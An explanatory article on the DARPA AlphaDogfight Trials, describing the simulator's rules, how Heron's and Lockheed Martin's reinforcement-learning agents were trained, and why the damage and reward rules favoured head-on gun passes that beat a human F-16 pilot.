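# Unanticipated tactics of AI air-combat agents in the AlphaDogfight Trials and the X-62 flights

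## What is a dogfight, and how did the AlphaDogfight Trials simulate one?

The AlphaDogfight Trials were a competition in 2019 and 2020 in which computer programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, organized the contest. Eight teams from companies and a university research institute entered. At the final event in August 2020, the winning program beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five fights, largely with a head-on shot that safety rules forbid pilots from taking in practice combat. Similar programs later flew a real jet, the X-62A, in mock combat against an F-16 flown by a human.

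### How pilots fight at close range

A dogfight, formally called within-visual-range combat, is air combat between aircraft close enough to see each other. In Vietnam, aircrews often could not use the long-range missiles that had looked likely to end dogfighting, and they had to win at close range. The US Navy still teaches dogfighting for that reason. According to the Naval Air Training Command's textbook for student pilots, *Flight Training Instruction, Basic Fighter Maneuvering Section Engaged Maneuvering* (2016), two fighters can still end up at close range because of jamming, a need to identify the target by eye, or a simple mistake with the switches.

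Students learn basic fighter maneuvers, the standard turns and positions for one-on-one air combat. Much of this follows from the fact that a fighter's gun points forward. To shoot, the pilot has to aim the whole aircraft, and the best place to do that is somewhere behind the opponent's tail, where the opponent cannot aim back. Pilots call the best part of that area the control zone. The Navy draws it as a cone from 2,000 to 4,000 feet behind the defender, 20 degrees wide at the near end and 40 at the far end. An attacker who arrives there with speed and angle under control can counter any defensive move and stay in the zone.

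Getting behind an opponent is hard because an attacker who comes in too fast may slide past the defender and end up in front, with the roles reversed. Pilots control their approach by choosing where to point the nose. Pointing ahead of the opponent closes the distance quickly and sets up a gun shot, while pointing behind the opponent slows the approach and leaves room to turn. A pilot can also dive to gain speed, or give up speed for a tighter turn, but has to regain the lost height or speed later.

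When neither side starts with an advantage, a dogfight usually opens with a merge, in which two fighters flying toward each other pass. If both pilots then turn across each other's tails, they fly two separate circles, and the aircraft that turns through more degrees per second tends to gain. If one pilot turns the other way, the two come around nose to nose on a single circle, and the aircraft with the smaller turning radius tends to win. In one standard Navy exercise, the flight leader calls "fight's on" only as the two jets pass, so all the fighting happens after the merge.

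### What DARPA wanted from a dogfight

DARPA wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019), which announced its Air Combat Evolution program, that dogfights "should be rare in the future". The program was about pilots' trust in software. DARPA pictured a pilot who commands a group of cheaper uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit and leaves the split-second flying to software. According to DARPA's *ACE* page, the human may set the overall strategy, pick the targets and choose the weapon, while the software handles the maneuvers and the tactics of the individual fight. This arrangement doesn't work if the pilot keeps taking back the controls. Dan Javorsek, the program's manager and a former F-16 pilot, told the Center for Public Integrity for *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* that fighter pilots did not yet inherently trust such systems, though he thought they were slowly coming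 around.

DARPA chose the dogfight partly because human pilots start learning combat maneuvers as soon as they can take off, navigate and land. It described dogfighting as the setting in which a new pilot's performance and trust are developed. A dogfight is also a convenient engineering problem. The aircraft behave in a highly nonlinear way, but the objective is clear, the outcome is measurable and physics limits what either side can do. DARPA planned to begin in simulation, move to small-scale aircraft and end with full-size jets, measuring pilots' trust along the way.

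Javorsek said the fights would become harder only once pilots trusted the algorithms to handle "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". A tournament that counts kills doesn't test whether pilots can trust an algorithm in this way. It can show that a program wins, which is a reason to take it seriously, but a program can win in ways that no pilot would have predicted.

DARPA held the trials before the main program, and formally outside it, to attract developers from gaming and simulation, including small companies and academics with little experience of working with the Defense Department. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. DeMay, White and colleagues, who worked on the contest at APL, list three questions it was meant to answer in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022): whether an algorithm could learn close-range air combat,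 whether the format would attract a varied set of companies, and whether a competition would speed up the work.

### The teams and the calendar

That October, DARPA (2019) announced the eight competitors: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They included one of the world's largest defense contractors and a four-person firm, and their methods ranged from pure machine learning to expert systems, in which people write the rules by hand. There was no prize money, but Javorsek called the fight against a human pilot the "grand prize".

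The teams started work on September 30, 2019. APL hosted the first trial in November and the second in January 2020, and in both the teams flew only against opponents that APL had programmed. Four months in, the leading entries were flying in a way that DeMay and colleagues thought resembled basic fighter maneuvers. DARPA had planned to hold the final in Las Vegas in the spring of 2020, in front of fighter pilots, but the pandemic delayed it to August and then moved it online. The delay gave the teams several more months, including scrimmages in May, when they first flew against each other, and in July.

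The final ran from August 18 to 20, in the format described in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020). On the first day each team flew against five APL programs, and on the second the teams fought each other in a round robin. The top four went into a knockout on the third day, and the champion then fought the human pilot five times from neutral starting positions. The pilot, call sign "Banger", was a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course.

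### The simulated fight

All eight teams used the same simulator. At its core was JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves through the air, loaded with a model of the F-16. DARPA had first planned on an F-15C. The most exact public account of the rules comes from the Lockheed Martin team, which finished second: Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe both the simulator and the agent they built for it. ("Agent" is the field's word for a program that observes a situation and acts in it.)

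An agent set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle controls fifty times per simulated second. A pilot gives the F-16's flight control system the same inputs through the stick, pedals and throttle lever. The agents therefore had to fly the aircraft, whereas agents in many earlier studies chose maneuvers such as "turn left" from a menu.

Pope and colleagues found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around one part in a million between graphics processors. Because the network controlled the aircraft fifty times a second, these differences sometimes added up and turned a win into a loss. The team fixed this by cutting off the extra decimals.

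The agents received perfect state information, meaning exact figures for the position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft and for the damage each had taken, so they could never lose track of the opponent. A pilot in a real cockpit has to find the opponent by eye, keep it in sight through hard turns and judge distance partly from how large it looks against the gunsight. DeMay and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about the results, list the perfect information among the unrealistic features of the agents' wins over expert pilots.

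The only weapon was the gun, which the simulator modeled without bullets. Each aircraft had an invisible cone in front of its nose, called the weapons engagement zone, which began 500 feet ahead, ended at 3,000 feet and had an opening angle of 2 degrees. The cone was less than 20 feet across at the near end and about 100 feet across at the far end. An opponent lost health for as long as it stayed inside, and lost it faster at shorter range. The Naval Air Training Command counts a kill in training after one second of accurate tracking with the gun. For a quick crossing shot, it tells students to pull the trigger more than a second early so that the bullets are already there when the target arrives. In the trials, an aircraft only had to point its nose at the opponent from the right distance.

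An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it went below the hard deck, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet that stood in for the ground. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

APL built a virtual-reality cockpit for the human pilot. The headset showed a normal fighter's head-up display plus extra information meant to roughly match what the agents had: the distance to the opponent, its relative altitude, how fast the gap was closing, health bars for both aircraft and an enlarged stick figure of the enemy jet. Current and former pilots helped APL design the display. The two sides may have had nearly the same information, but the human had to read it off a display while fighting, whereas the agent received it as numbers fifty times a second.

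### How the agents learned

Lockheed Martin's agent and the best of APL's practice opponents were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of the fight and takes an action, and the simulator returns a new state and a numerical reward. Early on, the actions are close to random. Over many thousands of fights, training makes actions that lead to more total reward more likely, while the agent still occasionally tries new ones to look for something better. The result is a policy, a learned rule that maps the agent's observations to actions. The simulator suited this kind of training well because it ran much faster than real time.

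The trouble is that a beginner almost never scores. In the trials the simulator's own reward was the damage an agent did, and an agent that moves the stick at random will hardly ever catch an opponent in a cone 2 degrees wide. It gets no reward and so has nothing to learn from. Reward shaping is one way around this: the designers add intermediate rewards and penalties for things they believe will help. Lockheed Martin's team gave points for getting behind the opponent, for example, and took points away for flying low. The penalty for low flight, at a height of $h$ feet, was

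$$r_{deck} = \frac{-4}{1 + e^{(h-1300)/20}}$$

This penalty is almost zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and nearly 4 at 1,200. The agent therefore starts losing points a few hundred feet above the hard deck, so it can learn to avoid the ground from the penalty as well as from lost fights.

DeMay and colleagues warn, however, that shaping is prone to encouraging behavior that the designers did not intend or that goes against the spirit of the game. It can also keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the designers have already specified part of the solution. APL mostly relied on a curriculum for its own agents. They started with an easier version of the task and moved one step closer to the full fight each time they won often enough.

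APL built a set of practice opponents of increasing skill, gave them to the teams before the first trial, and then kept improving them. The weakest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small changes of height and speed on a timer. "BUD FSM" was meant to stand in for a novice pilot. It identified the stage of the fight and played a scripted response. A scripted agent of this type could brake hard when an opponent closed in from behind, so that the opponent flew past. The strongest, "AlphaMav0", was the stand-in for an expert.

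APL trained AlphaMav0 by self-play, in which an agent fights current or earlier copies of itself, instead of scripting it. Whenever the newest version won often enough against the older ones, the software added a frozen copy of it to the pool and continued training. It rated every copy with the Elo system from chess and picked stronger opponents more often, but varied them enough that the agent did not just learn to beat one rival. The training used no human flying. There is no particular reason to expect a policy trained this way to resemble what flight schools teach, except where those methods also win under the simulator's rules.

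Pope and colleagues mixed the two approaches. Their agent started against easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, they added earlier versions of the agent and imitations of other teams' agents. It faced about thirty opponents in all, not counting self-play. The training software then chose opponents based on recent results, so the agent spent most of its time fighting the ones it had trouble beating. Some parts of the agent took up to a month to train.

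## What did the winning agent do against other programs and against a human pilot?

Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people, named its agent Falco after a character in the *Star Fox* video games. After the first two days of the August 2020 final, Falco ranked first, ahead of the agents from Lockheed Martin, PhysicsAI and Aurora Flight Sciences.

### The fights between programs

Each match in the knockout between these four teams had 20 fights from neutral starting positions. Heron beat Aurora 17-2 in one semifinal, and Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13-2 in the other. These scores count kills, so some semifinal fights must have ended without one. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16-4 in the final. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the event, attributed Heron's success to aggressive and highly accurate gun attacks from the front.

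Heron had 213 kills and 16 losses against other programs, according to the Center for Public Integrity. That is a win rate of 93 percent, excluding draws. In The Decoder's *Dogfight AI destroys Air Force pilots in VR test flight*, a Heron developer gives a win rate of nearly 85 percent. Both figures could be right if about 20 fights were draws, but neither outlet gives the number of draws.

The total also mixes strong and weak opponents. Even on the last day, one of the four finalists crashed three times. Lockheed Martin's agent was much harder to beat, and its four wins in the final accounted for a quarter of Heron's losses.

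Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that Heron had been well ahead in April, when the final was originally scheduled. Its agent then stopped improving for a while, and the other leading teams caught up. Heron pulled away again only near the end, and Darcey didn't know whether it would have won in June or July.

### The head-on pass

Falco turned toward its opponent as soon as a fight began. It flew straight at the other aircraft, firing its gun, and broke away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots also call this head-on gun attack a forward-quarter gunshot. If the first pass didn't finish the opponent, Falco tried to set up another.

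All of this happens very quickly. Two jets that fly toward each other at 500 miles per hour close the distance by almost 1,500 feet per second. At that speed an opponent passed through the gun's range, from 3,000 feet to 500, in about 1.7 seconds. The damage per second at a distance of $d$ feet, as Pope and colleagues give it, was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}$$

This is zero at 3,000 feet and rises to 1 at 500 feet, so an agent that keeps its nose on the opponent for the whole approach does three quarters of its damage in the second half. That is a reason to hold course until late. The gun did no damage inside 500 feet, but an agent that shoots until then has almost no time left to turn away, because at this speed the jets go from 500 feet apart to 100 in under 0.3 seconds.

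Both aircraft can shoot when they point straight at each other, and Falco usually won these head-on passes by aiming better. Ben Bell, a senior machine learning engineer at Heron, described the fights with Lockheed Martin's agent in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*. He said both aircraft were often doing damage at the same time. Heron won many of these exchanges because the other agent's nose drifted by a degree, which was enough to move the target out of its firing cone. Bell also said that Falco would enter a neutral merge for a 51 percent chance of a kill. Few pilots would risk their lives on those odds, though Falco's actual results were far better than 51 percent.

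Bell thought smooth control partly explained the good aim. Aviation Today quotes him as saying in a live YouTube question-and-answer session that Falco adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while most of its competitors seemed to use the full 50. With fewer corrections available, the agent had to line up on a path that would keep the opponent in the cone for the next few seconds. Darcey compared this to basketball, where a player who knows the right move still needs the body control to finish it. Heron wanted an agent that could first fly well and then learn to recognize opportunities.

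Heron did not program the head-on attack. Darcey attributes it to training, where ordinary maneuvering had started to produce a lot of draws and the agents that found another way to win did better.

Falco was also good at basic fighter maneuvers. Lockheed Martin's agent and the human pilot both declined the head-on pass in some of their fights, so the aircraft turned in two separate circles. Overt Defense quotes Darcey as saying that Falco then got behind them and shot from there.

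### Five fights against Banger

The human pilot, "Banger", flew for the District of Columbia Air National Guard and had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He had also watched Heron's earlier fights, so the head-on attack did not surprise him. Justin Mock, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school who commentated on the broadcast, predicted a very close contest.

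The five fights began at different altitudes. Banger began by following the basic rules of practice combat. When the agent, Falco, flew straight at him, he tried to get out of the way. This didn't help much, because Falco could twist around behind him more easily than a human pilot could, according to *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020). Falco won the first four fights in quick succession, reducing Banger's health in a series of looping merges.

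The accounts differ slightly on how fast these fights were. DeMay and colleagues describe quick kills at the merge and write that Banger survived the early passes only in the last fight. The Center for Public Integrity reports that his evasive flying saved him from a quick death, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says he lasted longer in each successive round. Pressman writes that the agent won all five rounds "in under two minutes", which could mean each round or all of them together. On either reading, Banger lasted well under the 300 seconds he needed for a draw.

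Before the fifth fight, Banger said on the broadcast that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working and that he was losing a lot of his health in the initial turn, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He said he wanted to reduce the separation between the aircraft so that he could press inside the agent's turn, or at least stay out of the area in front of its nose.

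Banger survived the first passes this time by maneuvering out of plane, which means climbing or diving out of the geometric plane of the opponent's turn. To follow, the opponent has to roll and aim again. Banger turned away from the agent at up to 9 G, nine times the force of gravity, and descended to 13,000 feet to draw it toward the ground. For a moment the agent could not get its nose low enough to shoot. A few seconds later it was behind him again, and it shot him down from just inside 3,000 feet, the gun's maximum range.

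Falco won the last fight from behind, so at least one of its five kills was conventional, although the match is famous for its head-on shots.

Banger never fired a shot in the match, meaning he never got the agent into his own cone. A head-on pass gives both sides a chance to shoot, but Banger was mostly trying to dodge. He said afterward that the agent was free of the training and thinking ingrained in an Air Force pilot. That training includes a ban on passing within 500 feet of another aircraft in practice fights.

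Bell said Falco changed its controls about 10 times a second. If so, Air & Space Forces Magazine is wrong to credit the agent with adjustments on a "nanosecond level". A tenth of a second is still quick for a human, but the agent's speed advantage was much smaller than the magazine suggests. Its steady aim and exact information probably mattered more.

The virtual-reality setup both hindered and helped Banger. Justin Lee, an F-35 instructor who used to fly the F-16, told Sandboxx News that the hardest part of a dogfight is perceiving what the adversary is doing. Pilots watch for tiny changes in the direction of the other aircraft's lift, which reveal its next move, and the headset's low resolution made these harder to see. But Banger could also pull 9 G repeatedly without feeling it. In a real jet those turns would have worn him out, and he relied on them most in the fifth fight.

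*AI Versus Ace* notes that the contest rules did not allow agents such as Falco to learn during the tournament, whereas Banger could learn during the match. Banger lasted longer as he got to know the agent, but he did not score a hit in five fights. A longer match might have shown whether he could find an effective counter.

### The other 5-0, and the score of 15-0

Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's second-placed agent, like Heron's, beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course 5-0. It took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side, and took advantage when the pilot made a mistake and gave up the control zone.

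Lockheed Martin's agent worked differently from Heron's. It consisted of three separately trained policies and a fourth that chose between them ten times a second. One was trained to reach the control zone behind the opponent. The other two were "shooters", one aggressive and one conservative, and their rewards for pointing at the opponent did not depend on which side they attacked from. Both companies' agents therefore shot at pilots from the front, so the tactic was not unique to Heron's program.

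Other programs could beat Lockheed Martin's agent, however. In testing, the version the team entered fought 300 times against an older version and two of its own shooter policies, from a mixture of good and bad starting positions, winning 191 fights and losing 57. It then lost the final to Heron 16-4. Yet both agents won all five of their fights against a human, so those results can't show which agent was stronger.

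Scharre (2023) writes in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, adapted from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, that Heron's agent beat an experienced pilot 15-0. Two reports from the time, DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) and Host's *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (2020), give the score as 5-0, and DeMay and colleagues repeat it two years later.

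The 15-0 score may combine the matches of three different agents. Pope and colleagues write that all four teams in the knockout had the chance to fight a Weapons Instructor Course graduate in a best-of-five match. Heron's five wins and Lockheed Martin's five make ten, and a sweep by PhysicsAI or Aurora would make fifteen. But these accounts give no result for either of those teams, and Scharre credits all 15 wins to Heron's agent without breaking them down. The question can't be settled from this evidence, and 5-0 is the score to use for Heron's match against Banger.

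### How much five fights can support

A 5-0 result is weaker evidence of the agent's superiority than a 15-0 result would be. If an agent has the same chance $p$ of winning each fight and the fights are independent, its chance of winning all five is $p^5$. For two equally good opponents this is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, so it's unlikely that Banger and the agent were evenly matched under these rules. But an agent that wins only 55 percent of its fights would still sweep about one match in twenty, so by the usual 5 percent standard, a 5-0 result rules out only win rates below about 55 percent. A 15-0 result would rule out win rates below about 82 percent.

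The real fights were not independent, because they involved the same pilot on the same day with the same headset, and Banger was changing his approach as he went. We would have learned a lot about Banger from more fights against him, but less about other pilots. DeMay and colleagues write that the top teams showed they could beat "expert human pilots", in the plural, which is some evidence about other pilots. They give scores only for Banger, though, and Pope and colleagues don't name the pilot whom Lockheed Martin's agent beat, who may also have been Banger.

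Banger also did no damage to Falco in the five fights it won, whereas an agent with a 55 percent win rate would normally take some damage on the way to five wins. Falco was therefore very likely much better than Banger at this particular game, despite the small number of fights.

The match format suited Falco, however. All five fights began from neutral positions, which quickly lead to a merge and a chance for a head-on shot. In the round robin between programs, the starting positions ranged from offensive to defensive. The match against Banger therefore didn't show how either side would have done if Banger had started behind Falco. Lee pointed out that real fights can begin in any direction and at any altitude.

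Heron's Darcey agreed that the agent had a great advantage over the human and said the goal had been to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. Mock called the agent's aim "superhuman" and, in Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), called the result "a giant leap", but he also warned that the simulation was very different from flying a real F-16. Javorsek, DARPA's program manager, restricted his praise to "this limited environment". He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would call the event a success if it convinced just a couple of pilots.

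## Why did the agents learn to attack head-on?

Falco and Lockheed Martin's agent both learned to attack head-on, although different companies had built them in different ways. Both trained in the same simulator, under the same rules for damage and victory, and a simple calculation shows how much those rules favored a head-on pass.

### What a head-on pass was worth

Each aircraft started a fight with a health of exactly 1, as Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat*, explain. An opponent in the firing cone lost health at a rate that rose in a straight line from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 per second at 500 feet. Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, closing at a constant $v$ feet per second, and one of them keeps perfect aim. The target is in range for $2500/v$ seconds and loses health at an average rate of one half per second, so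 the total is

$$\text{damage per pass} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{2500}{v} = \frac{1250}{v}$$

At a closing speed of 1,600 feet per second (about 545 miles per hour for each jet), the pass does 0.78 damage in just under 1.6 seconds. A second, equally good pass would destroy the opponent. Slower jets stay in range longer, and below a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second (about 425 miles per hour each), one perfect pass is enough.

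The damage formula didn't favor head-on shots, since an attacker behind an opponent did damage at a similar rate. At a steady 1,500 feet, the gun did 0.6 damage per second and killed in about 1.7 seconds. But two jets that start on equal terms can be nose to nose within seconds, whereas an agent has to win a turning fight to get behind a good opponent, and that may take minutes or never happen. The Navy's control zone isn't an especially good place to shoot from under these rules, because it begins 2,000 feet behind the defender, where a kill takes 2.5 seconds of steady aim, and its far half is out of range.

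The simulator's reward also favored quick kills. Pope and colleagues define it as the opponent's accumulated damage, averaged over the 300 seconds of a full fight, or zero if the agent loses all its own health. If a destroyed opponent counts as fully damaged for the rest of the 300 seconds, which seems to be the intention, a kill after 10 seconds earns about 0.97 and one after 150 seconds earns 0.5. Heron and Lockheed Martin trained their agents on their own rewards, so this formula can't fully explain what those agents did. But the tournament also counted kills, and an agent that spent 300 seconds maneuvering for position could end with only a draw.

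### Why slightly better aim was enough

In a head-on pass, both aircraft are the same distance from their target, so they do damage at the same rate whenever both are aiming correctly. The aircraft that keeps the other in its cone for longer therefore does more damage.

Suppose one agent is on target for 95 percent of the pass and the other for 75 percent, spread evenly. At 1,600 feet per second they do 0.74 and 0.59 damage, and both survive. Partway through the second pass, the more accurate agent kills the other, having lost 0.79 of its own health. In general, if the winner is on target for a share $p$ of the time and the loser for a smaller share $q$, the winner finishes with $1 - q/p$ of its health. With shares of 96 and 95 percent, it would have about 1 percent left. The tournament counted that the same as any other win, so a small but consistent advantage in aim could produce a large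 advantage in kills. This fits Pope and colleagues' account of the final, in which Heron's agent usually won with very little health left.

Aim varies from pass to pass, of course, and the better shot will sometimes lose. Whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how bad a loss is. Suppose a kill is worth 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss $-L$. An agent that wins the exchange with probability $p$ gets $p - L(1-p)$ points on average, so it should prefer the head-on pass to a certain draw when

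$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

Ben Bell of Heron told Sandboxx News that Falco put equal emphasis on damaging the opponent and on minimizing its own risk. That corresponds to $L = 1$ and a threshold of 50 percent, which matches his remark that the agent would take a 51 percent chance. A pilot who considers their own death nine times as bad as a kill is good would want a 90 percent chance. On Bell's account, Falco valued its own aircraft about as much as the enemy's, rather than having no self-preservation instincts to constrain it, as the Center for Public Integrity wrote. Bell added that Heron could adjust the agent to give its own safety more weight.

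Falco flew so close to its opponents because the cone reaches only 1 degree to either side of the nose. Suppose an agent flies straight, with its nose pointing along its path, and will miss the opponent by 20 feet. At 3,000 feet the opponent is 0.4 degrees off the nose, well inside the cone. At about 1,150 feet the opponent reaches the edge, and the agent loses its target before it can do the last 45 percent of the possible damage. To keep shooting until 500 feet, its path would have to miss by less than 9 feet. The agent could turn its nose back toward the opponent during the pass, but that would also bend its path toward a collision.

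An agent has very little time to correct its aim in a 1.6-second pass. Bell, quoted in Aviation Today (2020), said Falco had to plan its line three seconds ahead. At this closing speed, the aircraft come 4,800 feet closer in that time, so the agent had to choose its line well before the gun could do any damage. It did not have to aim ahead of the target, though, because the simulated gun was "essentially a laser beam", according to Fortune (2020).

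### Collisions, debris and the flight home

Flying almost straight at another jet should be dangerous even if nobody shoots. An agent that holds its aim until the jets are 500 feet apart has 0.31 seconds before they meet. Even if it could start a 9 G turn instantly, it would move only about 14 feet sideways in that time.

Pope and colleagues don't list collision among the ways to lose a fight, so under the rules as they give them, two jets that collided would both have flown on. The simulator may have had a collision check that they don't mention. Their agent's rewards also contained no penalty for a head-on collision. The only penalty for getting too close applied when the agent was chasing an opponent from behind, and was meant to prevent overshooting. Heron has not said whether Falco's rewards included any such penalty.

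Practice rules require pilots to pass at least 500 feet from the other aircraft. If the opponent holds its course, a jet on a collision course needs almost 1.9 seconds in a 9 G turn to move 500 feet sideways. The two aircraft close by nearly 3,000 feet in that time. A pilot who follows the rule therefore has to turn away just as the opponent comes into range and can hardly use the gun in a head-on pass, while an agent that ignores the rule can shoot throughout the pass.

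The score also left out debris. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range risks flying into the wreckage and sucking metal into the engine. If Falco had destroyed an opponent from 500 feet away, it would have reached the wreckage in about a third of a second, but the simulated fight was already over by then.

The agent also did not have to fly home or fight a second enemy. If it won with a fifth of its health left, the damage had no consequence, but a real jet that had taken four fifths of the cannon fire needed to destroy it would be unlikely to land.

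### How Lockheed Martin built its agent

Lockheed Martin called its agent PHANG-MAN, short for Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers. Pope and colleagues trained every part of it with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method that uses two kinds of neural network. The actor chooses an action, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training corrects the critic's estimates against the rewards that actually arrive, and shifts the actor toward actions that the critic rates highly. The word "soft" refers to an extra reward for variety. The method looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

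$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how varied the policy's choices are in situation $s_t$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. The entropy term makes the agent explore for longer, so it is less likely to settle on the first maneuver that works.

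The method also discounts later rewards, here by a factor of 0.99 per step. For a policy that acts fifty times a second, a reward two seconds away counts for 37 percent of its value, and one five seconds away for only 8 percent. Because a turning fight takes longer than the two seconds needed for a head-on pass, an agent with this discount gains little from starting one unless the designers also reward it for good positions along the way.

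They did this for the control-zone policy, one of PHANG-MAN's three basic policies, with help from retired fighter pilots. The other two were the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter. All three received the same information and differed mainly in their rewards and their starting positions in training fights.

| Reward or penalty | Control zone | Aggressive shooter | Conservative shooter |
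|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for being behind the opponent with the nose on it, penalty for the reverse | Yes | No | No |
| Reward for closing in when chasing, penalty for letting a pursuer close in | Yes | No | No |
| Penalty for pointing the nose away from the opponent, whatever the side of attack | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward for a gun shot, penalty for being in the opponent's sights | Yes | Yes, larger at short range | Yes, equal at all ranges |
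| Penalty for flying too low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for getting too close behind the opponent | Yes | No | No |

The control-zone reward depends on the adverse angle, Pope and colleagues' term for the angle between the opponent's tail and the attacker. The angle is small when the attacker is behind the opponent and large when it is in front. The shooters' rewards don't include this angle, so a shooter earns the same for pointing its nose at the opponent from the front, the side or the rear. After a neutral start, the front is the easiest of these positions to reach. The control-zone policy learned to settle in behind its opponent, while the aggressive shooter learned to fire from the side and head-on.

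This comparison is confounded because the shooters also trained from different starting positions. All their training fights began with one aircraft already in the other's firing cone, and the shooter was the attacker in half of them. The control-zone policy started half of its fights from random positions, so it had more practice at the long approach to a shot. This difference may explain some of the shooters' readiness to fire from anywhere.

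The two shooters differed in whether their rewards depended on range. The aggressive one earned more for close shots, as in the simulator's damage formula, and often took shots that did the most damage but left it open to a counterattack. In defense, it gave more weight to avoiding close shots than distant ones. The conservative one earned 3 points for a shot at any range and lost 3 when the opponent had one. It would hold a scoring position even if the damage came slowly, and it evaded more vigorously because it treated every threat as equally serious.

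The selector picked one of these three policies ten times a second. The team trained it last, with the three policies frozen. It did at least as well as the best of the three against any single opponent, and significantly better than any one of them across several opponents. It used a different mix of policies against a copy of itself than against an agent that moved at random.

The selector's reward combined damage with a smaller, continuous reward for pointing the nose at the opponent. Pope and colleagues tested one version of the agent without the pointing reward, and it won 150 of 300 test fights, lost 59 and drew 91. A later version with the pointing reward won 184, lost 58 and drew 58. Losses hardly changed, but about a third of the draws became wins. The versions also differed in a penalty for low flight and in some of their starting positions, so the pointing reward may not explain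 all of the improvement.

### Why Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final

PHANG-MAN was aggressive by the standards of a human pilot, but it lost the final 16-4 to Heron's agent, Falco. In most of the fights it did not survive the first exchange of head-on fire. Pope and colleagues found that PHANG-MAN scored 7 percent more shots than Falco, but its shots came from farther away and did less damage on average. Inside 800 feet, PHANG-MAN stopped attacking and turned to get a better position for the next exchange, while Falco kept attacking.

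A perfectly aimed pass that ends at 800 feet does $968/v$ damage instead of $1250/v$. At 1,600 feet per second, that is 0.61 instead of 0.78. The last 300 feet take less than a fifth of a second and account for about 23 percent of the damage. If both agents had aimed perfectly, PHANG-MAN would have finished the first pass with 0.22 health and Falco with 0.39.

This alone may explain why more shots did less damage. An agent that fires evenly from 3,000 feet down to 800 averages 0.44 damage per second on target, compared with 0.50 for one that continues to 500. If each "shot" is one simulator step with the opponent in the cone, 7 percent more shots at 12 percent less damage each give a total about 6 percent lower. The real totals would not match this estimate exactly, because they cover all 20 fights, including the four that PHANG-MAN won, in which it may have fired for a long time from behind.

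Bell explained the same fights differently, saying that the nose of Lockheed Martin's aircraft drifted a degree off target. The two explanations may describe the same moment. An agent that turns away at 800 feet takes its nose off the opponent, which could look like poor aim to a rival watching the replay. This is a guess, but PHANG-MAN took more shots, so it is unlikely that its aim was worse throughout.

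The team suspects that the agent learned to turn away because, in training, both aircraft had ten times their normal health. With a health of 10, a perfect pass at 1,600 feet per second removes only 8 percent, so a kill takes 13 such passes. Giving up a little damage for a better position makes sense when a dozen more exchanges will follow, but with the normal health of 1, the fight often ended in the first exchange.

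PHANG-MAN also received no signal that it was about to win. The simulator reported the opponent's health, but the team did not include it in the policies' inputs and gave no special reward for finishing an opponent off. An agent that could destroy a nearly dead opponent with another tenth of a second of fire would turn away as usual. Pope and colleagues write that they had inadvertently trained it to give away near victories. They don't report retraining the agent with normal health or with the opponent's health as an input, so both parts of this diagnosis remain untested.

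When PHANG-MAN survived the opening, it could generally get into a commanding position. Its plan was reasonable for a longer fight, and the team argues that the agent could make a trustworthy wingman when self-preservation matters most. The team has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because turning away at 800 feet looks much more sensible if the aircraft can collide.

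The weakness that Falco exploited did not help the human pilot, who lost 5-0 to PHANG-MAN. The 2021 paper describes PHANG-MAN as one of four agents to beat the pilot by that score, which suggests that all four semifinalists swept their matches. That would give the programs 20 wins in total, rather than the 15 that Scharre credits to Heron alone.

### How Heron trained Falco

Lockheed Martin published its formulas, but Heron described its training in interviews without giving any. Heron's vice president, Brett Darcey, told Janes that Heron won because it used reinforcement learning for everything from controlling the aircraft to choosing tactics, while its rivals used expert systems or hybrid hierarchical designs. People still had some influence on the result, because Heron replayed the agent's flights and reviewed them with a subcontractor, BGI, to find weaknesses.

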